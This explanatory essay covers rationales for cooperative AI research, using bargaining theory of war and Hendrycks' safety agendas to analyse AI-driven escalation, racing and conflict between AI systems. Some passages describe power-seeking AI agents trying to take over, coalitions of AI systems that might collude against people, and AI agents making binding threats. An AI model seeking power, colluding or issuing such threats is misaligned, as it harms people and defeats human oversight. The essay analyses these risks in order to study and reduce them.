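# Two Safety Rationales for Cooperative AI Research: Human Conflict Made Worse by AI, and Catastrophic Conflict Between AI Systems

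## Cooperative AI and the puzzle of costly conflict

Cooperative AI is a field of AI research on situations in which several parties could all be better off but cannot easily reach that outcome. It includes work on making AI agents able and disposed to cooperate, and on AI tools that help people cooperate. Some supporters count it as safety research for two different reasons: some worry that AI may worsen wars and races between humans, and others worry about conflict between the AI systems themselves.

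*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a programme for the field ahead of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The definition is broad, because two parties can gain from cooperating unless every gain for one is a loss for the other, which is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet many of machine learning's most famous multi-agent results came from chess, go and two-player poker, where the players have no common interest. Dafoe and colleagues found that roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were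 to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

An AI system can be an agent with its own cooperation problems or a tool that helps people cooperate. A self-driving car trying to cross several lanes of heavy traffic is an agent. The car beside it may be willing to make room, but only if the first car can credibly promise to keep moving and not stay in the gap. A translation program, a reputation system or an algorithm for group decisions is a tool that makes it easier for the people using it to reach agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its introductory course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, describes the field as both addressing the risks of interactions among advanced AI systems and using AI to enhance human cooperation.

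In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word "principal" for the actor on whose behalf an agent acts, whether a person, a group or an entity such as a firm or a state. Most AI alignment researchers study how to make an agent want what its single principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem. They see cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems, where several principals have preferences that count, and they take those preferences as given. Perfect alignment solves the vertical problem but can leave the horizontal one unsolved, since two faithful agents may serve principals who want the same territory.

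### Two reasons to call it safety research

The human-conflict rationale is that AI may make wars and races among people, firms and states more likely or more destructive, for instance by speeding up military decisions or by rewarding the developer who takes the fewest precautions. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, argues that making each AI system reliable is not enough, because many of the dangers come from developers, nations and other actors who each pursue their own interest. If that is right, research that helps people reach and keep agreements reduces the danger even if no AI system ever starts a conflict. Dafoe and colleagues listed disarmament and the avoidance of nuclear war among the problems that better cooperation might eventually ease.

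The AI-conflict rationale is that advanced AI systems may fight, threaten one another or fail to agree, with catastrophic results. Its most persistent advocate is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" here means relative to expected future suffering. In the preface to its research agenda, the Center singles out threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, which it thinks may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

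An earlier version of that definition counted anything that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. A reader of the agenda pointed out that an intergalactic civilisation could meet that standard by devoting 0.01 per cent of its resources to programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature. The newer version compares an event with the suffering one should expect anyway, so an event is less likely to qualify on size alone. People can worry about AI conflict without accepting either version. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that more cooperative AI would be valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future, and it cites the agenda of Dafoe and colleagues as work with other motives.

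### Why fighting is a puzzle

Both rationales assume that capable parties might end up in a ruinous fight. This is not obvious, because if both sides can foresee roughly how a war will end, they could settle on that result at the start and keep what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) built the standard treatment of the problem, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, around this observation, and complained that most existing theories of war did not address it. Showing that war has attractions for each side explains little without also showing why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred.

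In a simple example of the model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both sides better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

In general, let the prize be worth 1, let A win with probability p, and let war cost A an amount c and B an amount d. A will accept any share above p − c, and B will accept any split that gives A less than p + d. The range between these limits has width c + d, the total cost of the war, which does not depend on p. If A becomes stronger, the range shifts in A's favor but stays just as wide. Costlier wars leave more room for agreement. Costs here are measured relative to what each side stands to win, so two states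 with little to gain from beating each other face a high cost in this sense even if the fighting would do them modest damage.

The argument rests on three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the prize can be divided. The third seems the weakest, since a throne, for example, can't be split, but Fearon gives this objection little weight because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. He also cites evidence that Mafia families have allotted construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars among themselves. In the example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to fighting. The loser would still have to honour the result, which is a separate problem.

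Fearon also considers only states that act as single, rational decision-makers. He sets aside leaders who misjudge, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, though he thinks the second problem is very important in practice. His theory therefore identifies what can go wrong even when everybody reasons well, and real conflicts have further causes.

### Private information

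In another version of the example, A still believes its chance of winning is 0.6, but B believes A's chance is only 0.3. B expects to win with probability 0.7, so it values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and demands at least that much. A still demands at least 50. The demands add up to 110 and the prize is 100, so no split satisfies both.

A smaller disagreement would still have left room for a deal. If B had put A's chance of winning at 0.45, B would have demanded 45, leaving 5 to bargain over. The bargaining range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of the war. Here that happens if B puts A's chance below 0.4.

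Two intelligent parties might disagree this much because they differ in temperament or analytical skill, but Fearon does not count that as a fully rational explanation. Rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so they can differ only if each has private information, meaning facts about its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. Private information alone does not explain the disagreement, because the parties could share it. They don't because each gains by misleading the other. A weak party wants to look strong to get a better deal, and a strong one may need to hide how it plans to win.

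The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows both obstacles. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need for real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%, provided it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to well over 100%. Japan's estimate was more accurate because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would have been useless because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

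War can occur even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose both accept that A wins with probability 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. To avoid war, B would give up at most 70 if its cost is 10 and at most 90 if its cost is 30. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that B's cost is 30, it expects 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, where 50 is A's expected payoff from war. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B cannot dissuade A by saying that its costs are low, because a B with high costs would say the same. German leaders in July 1914 discounted Russian warnings for this reason; the German foreign secretary wrote that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

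A party can make its warnings believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But such a signal works because it creates a real risk of war, so it does not reliably make anyone safer.

### Commitment problems

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. Both sides see a deal that they prefer to fighting, but they don't make it because one of them would have reason to break it later and no outside power would stop them. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate.

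Using the same numbers, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 75 − 10 = 65. B, which wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first, must get at least 45, so the demands again total 110. Both sides know all of this, and both would prefer many splits to a war, since they cannot both have the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to stick to any of them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war so directly. European leaders before 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of splits both sides would accept, which leaves less room for the mistakes that private information produces. He considers a different version of the problem more common in history, in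 which one side is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise to show restraint later.

Political scientists have largely adopted this way of thinking. The textbook *Formal Models of Crisis Bargaining* presents it as the prevailing paradigm for the study of war and sorts explanations into the same two classes, incomplete information and commitment problems. The theory also makes sense of the research programme drawn up by Dafoe and colleagues, which names four capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. The first two bear on private information, the third bears on commitment problems, and the fourth would supply the missing authority to enforce agreements.

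### Who is bargaining

A and B in the model can be people, companies or machines as well as states. Hammond and colleagues, who cite Fearon on the causes of costly conflict, call an outcome a "conflict" if the parties' interests partly overlap and some alternative would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. This includes lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars. The two safety rationales differ in who the parties are.

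In the human-conflict rationale, A and B are governments or developers, and AI changes their strength, their information or how quickly they must decide. For example, the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to states racing towards superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, with commitment problems contributing more than the other mechanism.

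In the AI-conflict rationale, the AI systems are themselves the bargaining parties. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading to norms for settling space. In one familiar kind of failure, one agent locks in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource, the other locks in a demand for 70, and each then does whatever it had resolved to do if talks failed. DiGiovanni assumes away private information for simplicity and makes the agents' commitments fully credible, so conflict can result from their ability to commit rather than, as with Fearon's gunslingers, from an inability to do so. If AI systems turn out to have this ability, it could prevent one kind of conflict but cause another.

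The two rationales can also apply to the same conflict. Dafoe and colleagues expect people to hand more of their dealings to AI agents, so that cooperation succeeds or fails between the agents rather than between the people they represent. A dispute between two governments whose AI negotiators have authority to make binding threats would be both a human conflict and a conflict between AI systems.

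## What the machine learning safety agendas say about cooperation

The AI-conflict rationale is clearly associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk. The human-conflict rationale is harder to trace. Its most likely source is a group of research agendas that Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote with colleagues in 2021 and 2022. These agendas treat war and political crisis as matters for AI safety, and they mention cooperative AI. But most of their discussion of preventing war appears in their arguments for other kinds of research.

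### One sentence in 2021

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research into four areas. Robustness research builds systems that withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring research detects hazards, and alignment research tries to give systems the right goals. The fourth area, systemic safety, uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the wider setting where AI operates, because AI systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when that setting is insecure or turbulent.

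Hendrycks and colleagues discussed two systemic problems in detail, cyberdefence and the quality of leaders' decisions, but gave cooperation only one sentence. They noted that their list was incomplete and that auditing tools for regulators might also belong on it. They then wrote that using machine learning to facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area", citing Dafoe and colleagues, but didn't explain why this would improve safety. The sentence also covers only half the field, because it treats AI as a tool for cooperation and leaves out AI agents that have to cooperate themselves. Cooperation is not among the twelve research problems rated in an appendix.

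Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the risk of war in their section on decision-making. They argue that although nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, misunderstanding and political turbulence brought humanity close to catastrophe several times during the Cold War. They expect future crises to be similarly risky as states turn machine learning into weapons. They propose systems that forecast geopolitical events and advisory systems that raise considerations a leader might have missed, in the hope of reducing rash decisions and "inadvertent escalation". Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only the data available before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts what followed.

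This argument is based on human conflict, but its remedy is better judgement, which does little to reveal what a rival is hiding or to make its promises credible. Those problems call for the work on communication and commitment that Dafoe and colleagues proposed. Someone worried about war has reason to want both kinds of research, but the 2021 paper argues only for research that improves judgement.

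Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that competing companies take shortcuts on safety, and that fear of falling behind foreign rivals can obstruct regulation. They propose expanding the safety research community, which would make safe systems cheaper to build and so reduce the temptation to skimp on safety. A cooperation researcher would be more likely to look for an agreement among the rivals.

### A full problem area in 2022

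Two texts from June 2022 gave cooperative AI its own entry in a list of AI safety problems. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, discussed many of the 2021 problems and a few new ones in terms of existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) included a shorter version of the same list.

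This may have been less of a change of mind than it looks. Hendrycks explains that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so its brevity about cooperation is weak evidence of what its authors thought.

The aim in the new entry is to make cooperation failures rarer and less severe, and to help people and AI systems escape poor equilibria. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. A standard example is the stag hunt, which the *Schedule* for Hendrycks's online ML Safety Course lists under the cooperative AI lecture. Suppose two hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. If both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone, so they each stay at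 2 when they could have 4. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of an inadequate technology that people depend on because of strong network effects, meaning that each user stays because the others do. Nobody in these examples wants to harm anybody, so helping people out of a poor equilibrium can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent a war.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe these poor equilibria as arising between humans and AIs, or among AIs, which does not obviously cover two governments that can't reach an agreement. The research Hendrycks and Mazeika envisage is also mostly about artificial agents that help strangers, return favours and take an interest in whether others achieve their goals, along with coordination and reputation systems. The 2021 sentence, by contrast, was about AI as a tool.

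Yet the first benefit they name is a social one, that cooperation makes conflict less likely and the world less politically turbulent. This is the closest either text comes to giving the human-conflict rationale for cooperative AI. They don't say whose conflicts they mean, though "politically turbulent" suggests human ones. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* contains the same sentence about conflict and turbulence, but in the last of ten supplementary motivations, after a long argument about controlling dangerous AI systems.

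The entry on cyberdefence is much more explicit about war. Automated cyberattacks could take down power grids and set off conflicts between great powers, and such conflicts push states to search for devastating new weapons, including weaponised AI. Hendrycks records the objection that if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to be a large one either. This is a good reply to the claim that the war itself would end humanity. It is less damaging to the argument that war matters because it makes states reckless with AI, although that argument needs evidence that war would have this effect.

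Hendrycks and Mazeika also go through eight hazards and name the research that might reduce each. Under weaponised AI, they discuss all three systemic areas. They expect cyberdefence to make conflicts less likely by weakening the incentive for cyberattacks, and better decision-making to reduce conflict and turbulence. They present cooperative AI as a way to help rein in the weaponised AIs, though only partially, and not as a way to prevent war. Elsewhere in the list, they suggest it as protection against deceptive and power-seeking agents, and as a way out of bad equilibria that might otherwise become permanent.

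Hendrycks also lists a criticism of the idea that cooperation would make the world calmer. Cooperation connects systems more closely, which can make failures spread faster and extreme events more extreme. The financial system is an example of both the gains and the danger.

### The ratings

Both 2022 texts rate each problem from 1 to 3 on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and they agree about the systemic areas.

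| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better decision-making by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the 2021 paper, an importance of 2 meant that progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and a 3 was for the more plausible ones. Hendrycks gives cyberdefence a 2 because reckless actors who are prevented from stealing a powerful system might build their own, and gives decision-making a 2 because it would not solve any fundamental safety problem by itself. Cooperative AI gets a 3 because it is the systemic area most directly targeted at existential risk from AI. The extra point probably reflects the hope of controlling dangerous AI systems more than that of preventing wars, since Hendrycks recommends the other two areas partly because they could help prevent wars.

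One shouldn't read too much into the 3 for importance, however, because Hendrycks and Mazeika gave that top rating to nine of their twelve problems and called all the values rough estimates. The low tractability score is more unusual, since only transparency and automated moral philosophy scored as low. On the 2021 scale, a 1 means that even a large research effort would probably not be very fruitful yet. Hendrycks explained that meaningful research on several agents making sequences of decisions was especially difficult at the time, so the score reflects the methods of 2022 and may have become outdated sooner than the others.

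### Reining in power-seeking AI

The longest argument for cooperative AI in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* is that if some AI agents seek power, the others may be able to stop them by cooperating. This argument belongs to neither of the two rationales. Hendrycks expects a world with many AI agents, aligned in different ways, partly because groups often make better decisions than individuals and partly because agents have reasons not to hand all control to a central one.

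This works only if the cooperating agents are together more powerful than the agent they oppose. Suppose that computing power were all that mattered, that a power-seeking AI held 30 per cent of it, and that ten other systems held 7 per cent each. Although the ten would hold 70 per cent between them, at least five would have to act together to win, because four would have only 28 per cent. Limiting how much hardware any one system can acquire would also help, and Hendrycks suggests tracking the flow of GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run.

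Hendrycks supports the idea by pointing out that the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because AI systems might differ from one another far more than people do. Hendrycks also concedes that small advantages grow into large ones in some settings, and that the world may be moving towards domination by a few at the top.

In this argument, cooperation between AI systems is a defence against a power-seeking AI system taking over. The defence might require the cooperating systems to threaten or fight that system. Someone persuaded by the AI-conflict rationale would consider such a fight a serious harm even if the cooperating systems won. The argument also depends on the coalition not turning against people itself, a danger the agendas discuss as collusion.

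Hendrycks also gives the AI-conflict rationale in the same post, but only briefly. One of the supplementary motivations is that superintelligences, each fully aligned with one individual, could end up with their owners in "game-theoretic tragedies". This is the horizontal problem that Dafoe and colleagues describe.

### The course and the textbook

The AI-conflict rationale is much more prominent in the online course. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022) presents cooperative AI as a way to reduce the risk of "catastrophic conflicts between AI systems", and adds that aligning single systems may not be enough when there are many of them. It doesn't mention wars between states. It says the field "is currently being studied" for this purpose, which might describe other researchers' motives more than the course designers' own, but it is the reason the designers chose to give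 students.

One of those students, an engineer from the oil and gas industry with no working experience of machine learning, reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022). The engineer understood the lecture to be about using AI to design mechanisms that would help society adapt as AI reshaped the world, and could not see why AI would be better at this than economists. The engineer wrote that the relevance of cooperative AI to machine learning safety was "not clear to me", and had similar doubts about forecasting and cyberdefence. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course and commented on a draft of the review, responded to the point about cyberdefence but not to those about cooperative AI and forecasting.

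Elsewhere in the same review, the engineer liked the lecture for its relevance to multipolar failure, in which things go badly wrong in a world with many powerful AI systems. So the engineer's doubt was about using AI to help people cooperate, while the problem of many interacting AI systems seemed a proper subject for a safety course. This is one reader's reaction, and the engineer warned that the criticisms might reflect ignorance of the field, but the doubt is reasonable. A lecture that recommends AI as an aid to human cooperation needs to explain what AI would contribute and why the result would be safer AI as well as a better-run society.

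Hendrycks later organised the material differently. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025), the print edition of the AI Safety Book, puts systemic safety in a chapter on single-agent safety. The online summary and review questions for *Systemic Safety* mention cyberattacks, pandemics and disinformation, but not cooperation. The book covers cooperation and conflict four chapters later, under collective action problems, where it uses bargaining theory to examine why AI agents might fight one another or humans when they could negotiate.

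The machine learning safety tradition therefore has at least three reasons to value cooperative AI. One is the fear that AI may make human conflict worse, which helps to explain why systemic safety exists as a category. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that cooperation makes conflict less likely. The same group of writers also wants to control power-seeking AI and to prevent conflict between AI systems, and each of these is the main reason given in at least one text.

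The agendas also don't explain how a more cooperative AI system would stop a war, for example by making a promise between two hostile governments easier to believe, though they do explain how a cyberattack or a leader's misjudgement might start one. This is the step that the human-conflict rationale most needs. The agendas are good evidence that safety researchers took human conflict seriously, but the argument that cooperative AI would reduce it needs other sources.

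## The case that AI makes human conflict worse

The argument from human conflict to cooperation research has four steps. AI changes the conditions in which states and firms compete. Those changes make war or a reckless race more likely. The result could be a catastrophe. Research on cooperation can make that catastrophe less likely. The safety agendas argued mostly for the first three steps, which someone could accept while still thinking that funding should go to diplomacy instead.

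Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed an "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape control. They feared that competition would push armies to automate warfare and companies to put profit before safety, although nobody would benefit from the result. In 2023 this was largely a forecast, but there is now good evidence for the first step of the argument, that militaries would use AI in war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (April 2026) reported that the US military had struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and had used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages.

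Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined six ways AI might lead to war, including shifts in the balance of power, accidents and bad advice from software. They concluded that none was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight catches mistakes. A good argument that AI will cause wars therefore has to explain how AI would weaken these restraints.

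### Faster decisions and automated retaliation

Managing a crisis takes time. In October 1962, US warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, and its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

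AI could remove such pauses even if no one wants to remove them. Suppose one side uses software to interpret its sensors and choose targets faster than a human staff could. Its rival now risks losing its forces while its officers are still deliberating, so it lets software begin the response. The first side then has a reason to automate its own response too. Once both have done so, a false alarm on one side can trigger a real attack, which the other side's software will correctly detect as real.

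In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He doubts that hotlines and diplomatic channels would be quick enough to stop one. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that one could start if automated border patrols fired on each other by accident, or if a system that predicts conflict wrongly warned a government of an imminent attack.

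How much this matters depends on how good the software is compared with the people it replaces. As an invented example, suppose two rivals' warning systems each produce one convincing false alarm a decade, and the officers on duty recognise 99 out of 100 of them. An accidental attack then happens about once every 500 years, or about once every five years if the systems retaliate without human approval. Software that recognised false alarms better than Petrov did would make everyone safer. The worry is that competition will lead armies to automate before they know whether their software is better or worse than their officers.

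Leaders may refuse to give up control, at least over the worst weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a US defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. This is good evidence against the fear that leaders will let AI launch nuclear weapons. But the agreement doesn't cover the drones, air defences and cyberweapons that a war might begin with, and a president with sole authority over the nuclear arsenal could still face a war that software had already escalated.

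The evidence on either side is thin. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative war games, though some researchers have found worrying tendencies to escalate in language models. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic but that "circuit breakers" were vital. A stock exchange can impose circuit breakers on its traders, but rival armies have no comparable authority over them, so they would have to agree on circuit breakers and trust each other to leave them switched on.

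### Hidden forces that are easier to find

Nuclear deterrence depends on hiding weapons. A state is safe from a surprise attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy some of the attacker's cities. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. AI might find them by combining data from many sensors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and AI systems that can locate every mobile launcher.

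Suppose a state has 20 hidden launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each one with probability 0.9. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If a fairly small improvement in detection raises that probability to 0.99, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent, and a frightened leader might consider an attack that would have been reckless before.

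Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has reason to keep them closer to hair-trigger alert and to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. This makes the problem of speed worse, because false alarms are most dangerous when both sides believe they must use their weapons or lose them.

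Fearon thinks that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. The defender also has cheap countermeasures. Suppose a state with 20 launchers adds 80 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real ones. The attacker then has to destroy all 100 targets to be sure of disarming the state. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, the chance of success falls from 82 per cent to 37 per cent. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, nuclear powers could move them into lakes. A colleague of Fearon's suggested Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

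This argument is convincing about the long run, but Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could itself be dangerous, and that an improved first-strike capability could increase each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not it works. The most plausible danger is therefore a period when one government thinks its weapons have become vulnerable but has not yet built the decoys.

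### Cutting corners to stay ahead

The race to build advanced AI could cause a catastrophe without a war. A developer that tests its systems thoroughly releases them later, and if its rivals don't wait, it loses customers or military advantage. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers had once been given many months with some new models, but by then they were getting days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but only part, since companies kept releasing models with problems they knew about or could easily have found.

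Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. States in an AI race might accept much larger risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. The overall risk grows with the number of competitors. If five projects each accept an independent 10 per cent risk of a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

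Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not a prisoner's dilemma. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The usual case for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that reflect this view and then make two changes.

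| Outcome | Usual view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side races alone | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They lower the value of a joint race because it makes several catastrophes more likely, including misuse, preventive war and a takeover by misaligned AI. A race also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next arrives, and laws and institutions adapt even more slowly. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

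With these payoffs, racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. So a government should still race if it thinks its rival might race and that it cannot change how likely this is. The case against racing therefore relies on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much influence is needed. If the rival would respond to racing by racing with probability 0.9, the expected payoff of racing is 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2. Holding back has a higher expected payoff only if it lowers that probability below 0.6, because 3 − 3 × 0.6 is also 1.2.

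The conclusion changes if a joint race would be worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that this is possible because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. A government that believed this would have reason to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race. Much of the disagreement about racing is probably about which of these outcomes would be worse.

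They also denied that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. That judgement was about mid-2025, and any of those facts could change quickly. The US government had just published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Scharre doubts that the military contest is an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He thinks the real competition is over whose armed forces can adopt the technology. But Brundage's evidence about shorter testing comes from competition between companies, which can happen without an arms race between governments.

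### Sudden shifts of power

War can also break out when both sides are careful and well informed. Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake in each of two periods, and a war now would settle both. One state would win that war with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to it. If it waits, its rival will develop powerful AI and its chance of winning will fall to 0.1. Fighting in the second period would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so the rival would not need to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the first state, even if the rival hands over the whole prize today. Because war now is worth 110, the first state attacks.

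If its chance fell only to 0.4, fighting later would be worth 30. The rival would have to offer it at least that much in the second period, and peace could be worth as much as 130. Both states would prefer this to war.

In the first case, the rival would promise more than 0 to prevent the attack, but it cannot credibly commit to keeping that promise. Powell (2006) showed that the same commitment problem underlies several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars, coups and civil wars. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

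The example assumes that the rising state will concede only what its rival could win by force, but it might concede more. If war would also cost the rising state 10, it would give up as much as 20 in the second period to avoid fighting. Peace could then be worth up to 120 to the declining state, which is enough to prevent the war. Such concessions are less effective when the future is longer. With three periods, war now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to the declining state. If its chance of winning then falls to 0.1, the rising state can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a war over the last two periods, so it would give up at most 30 of the remaining 200. Peace is then worth at most 130 to the declining state, so it attacks.

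Powell also gives a rule for patient states with an indefinite future. The declining state attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. A fall of 12 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but no fall is enough if war destroys half of it, because Δ would have to be greater than 1.

AI could make Δ unusually large and sudden. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems carry out AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a chance of more than 50 per cent that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. No other state could then punish that country for breaking its promises.

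Nuclear weapons weaken both parts of this argument. A nuclear war would destroy so much that d would be enormous, and Fearon thinks Δ would be small, because a technological lead does not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. States have also held back in the past, as when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. So an all-out war to stop a rival's AI project looks unlikely between nuclear powers. A cyberattack or a missile strike on a data centre is easier to imagine, since it would do far less damage, at least if it did not escalate.

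Better information would prevent some wars, but not the one in the example. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks faster and more open development might be safer, and that AI itself could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. That is a reasonable answer to the private-information problem, but both states in the example already know everything, including when the shift will come. If a spy agency confirmed that a rival was six months from superintelligence, the attack might come sooner.

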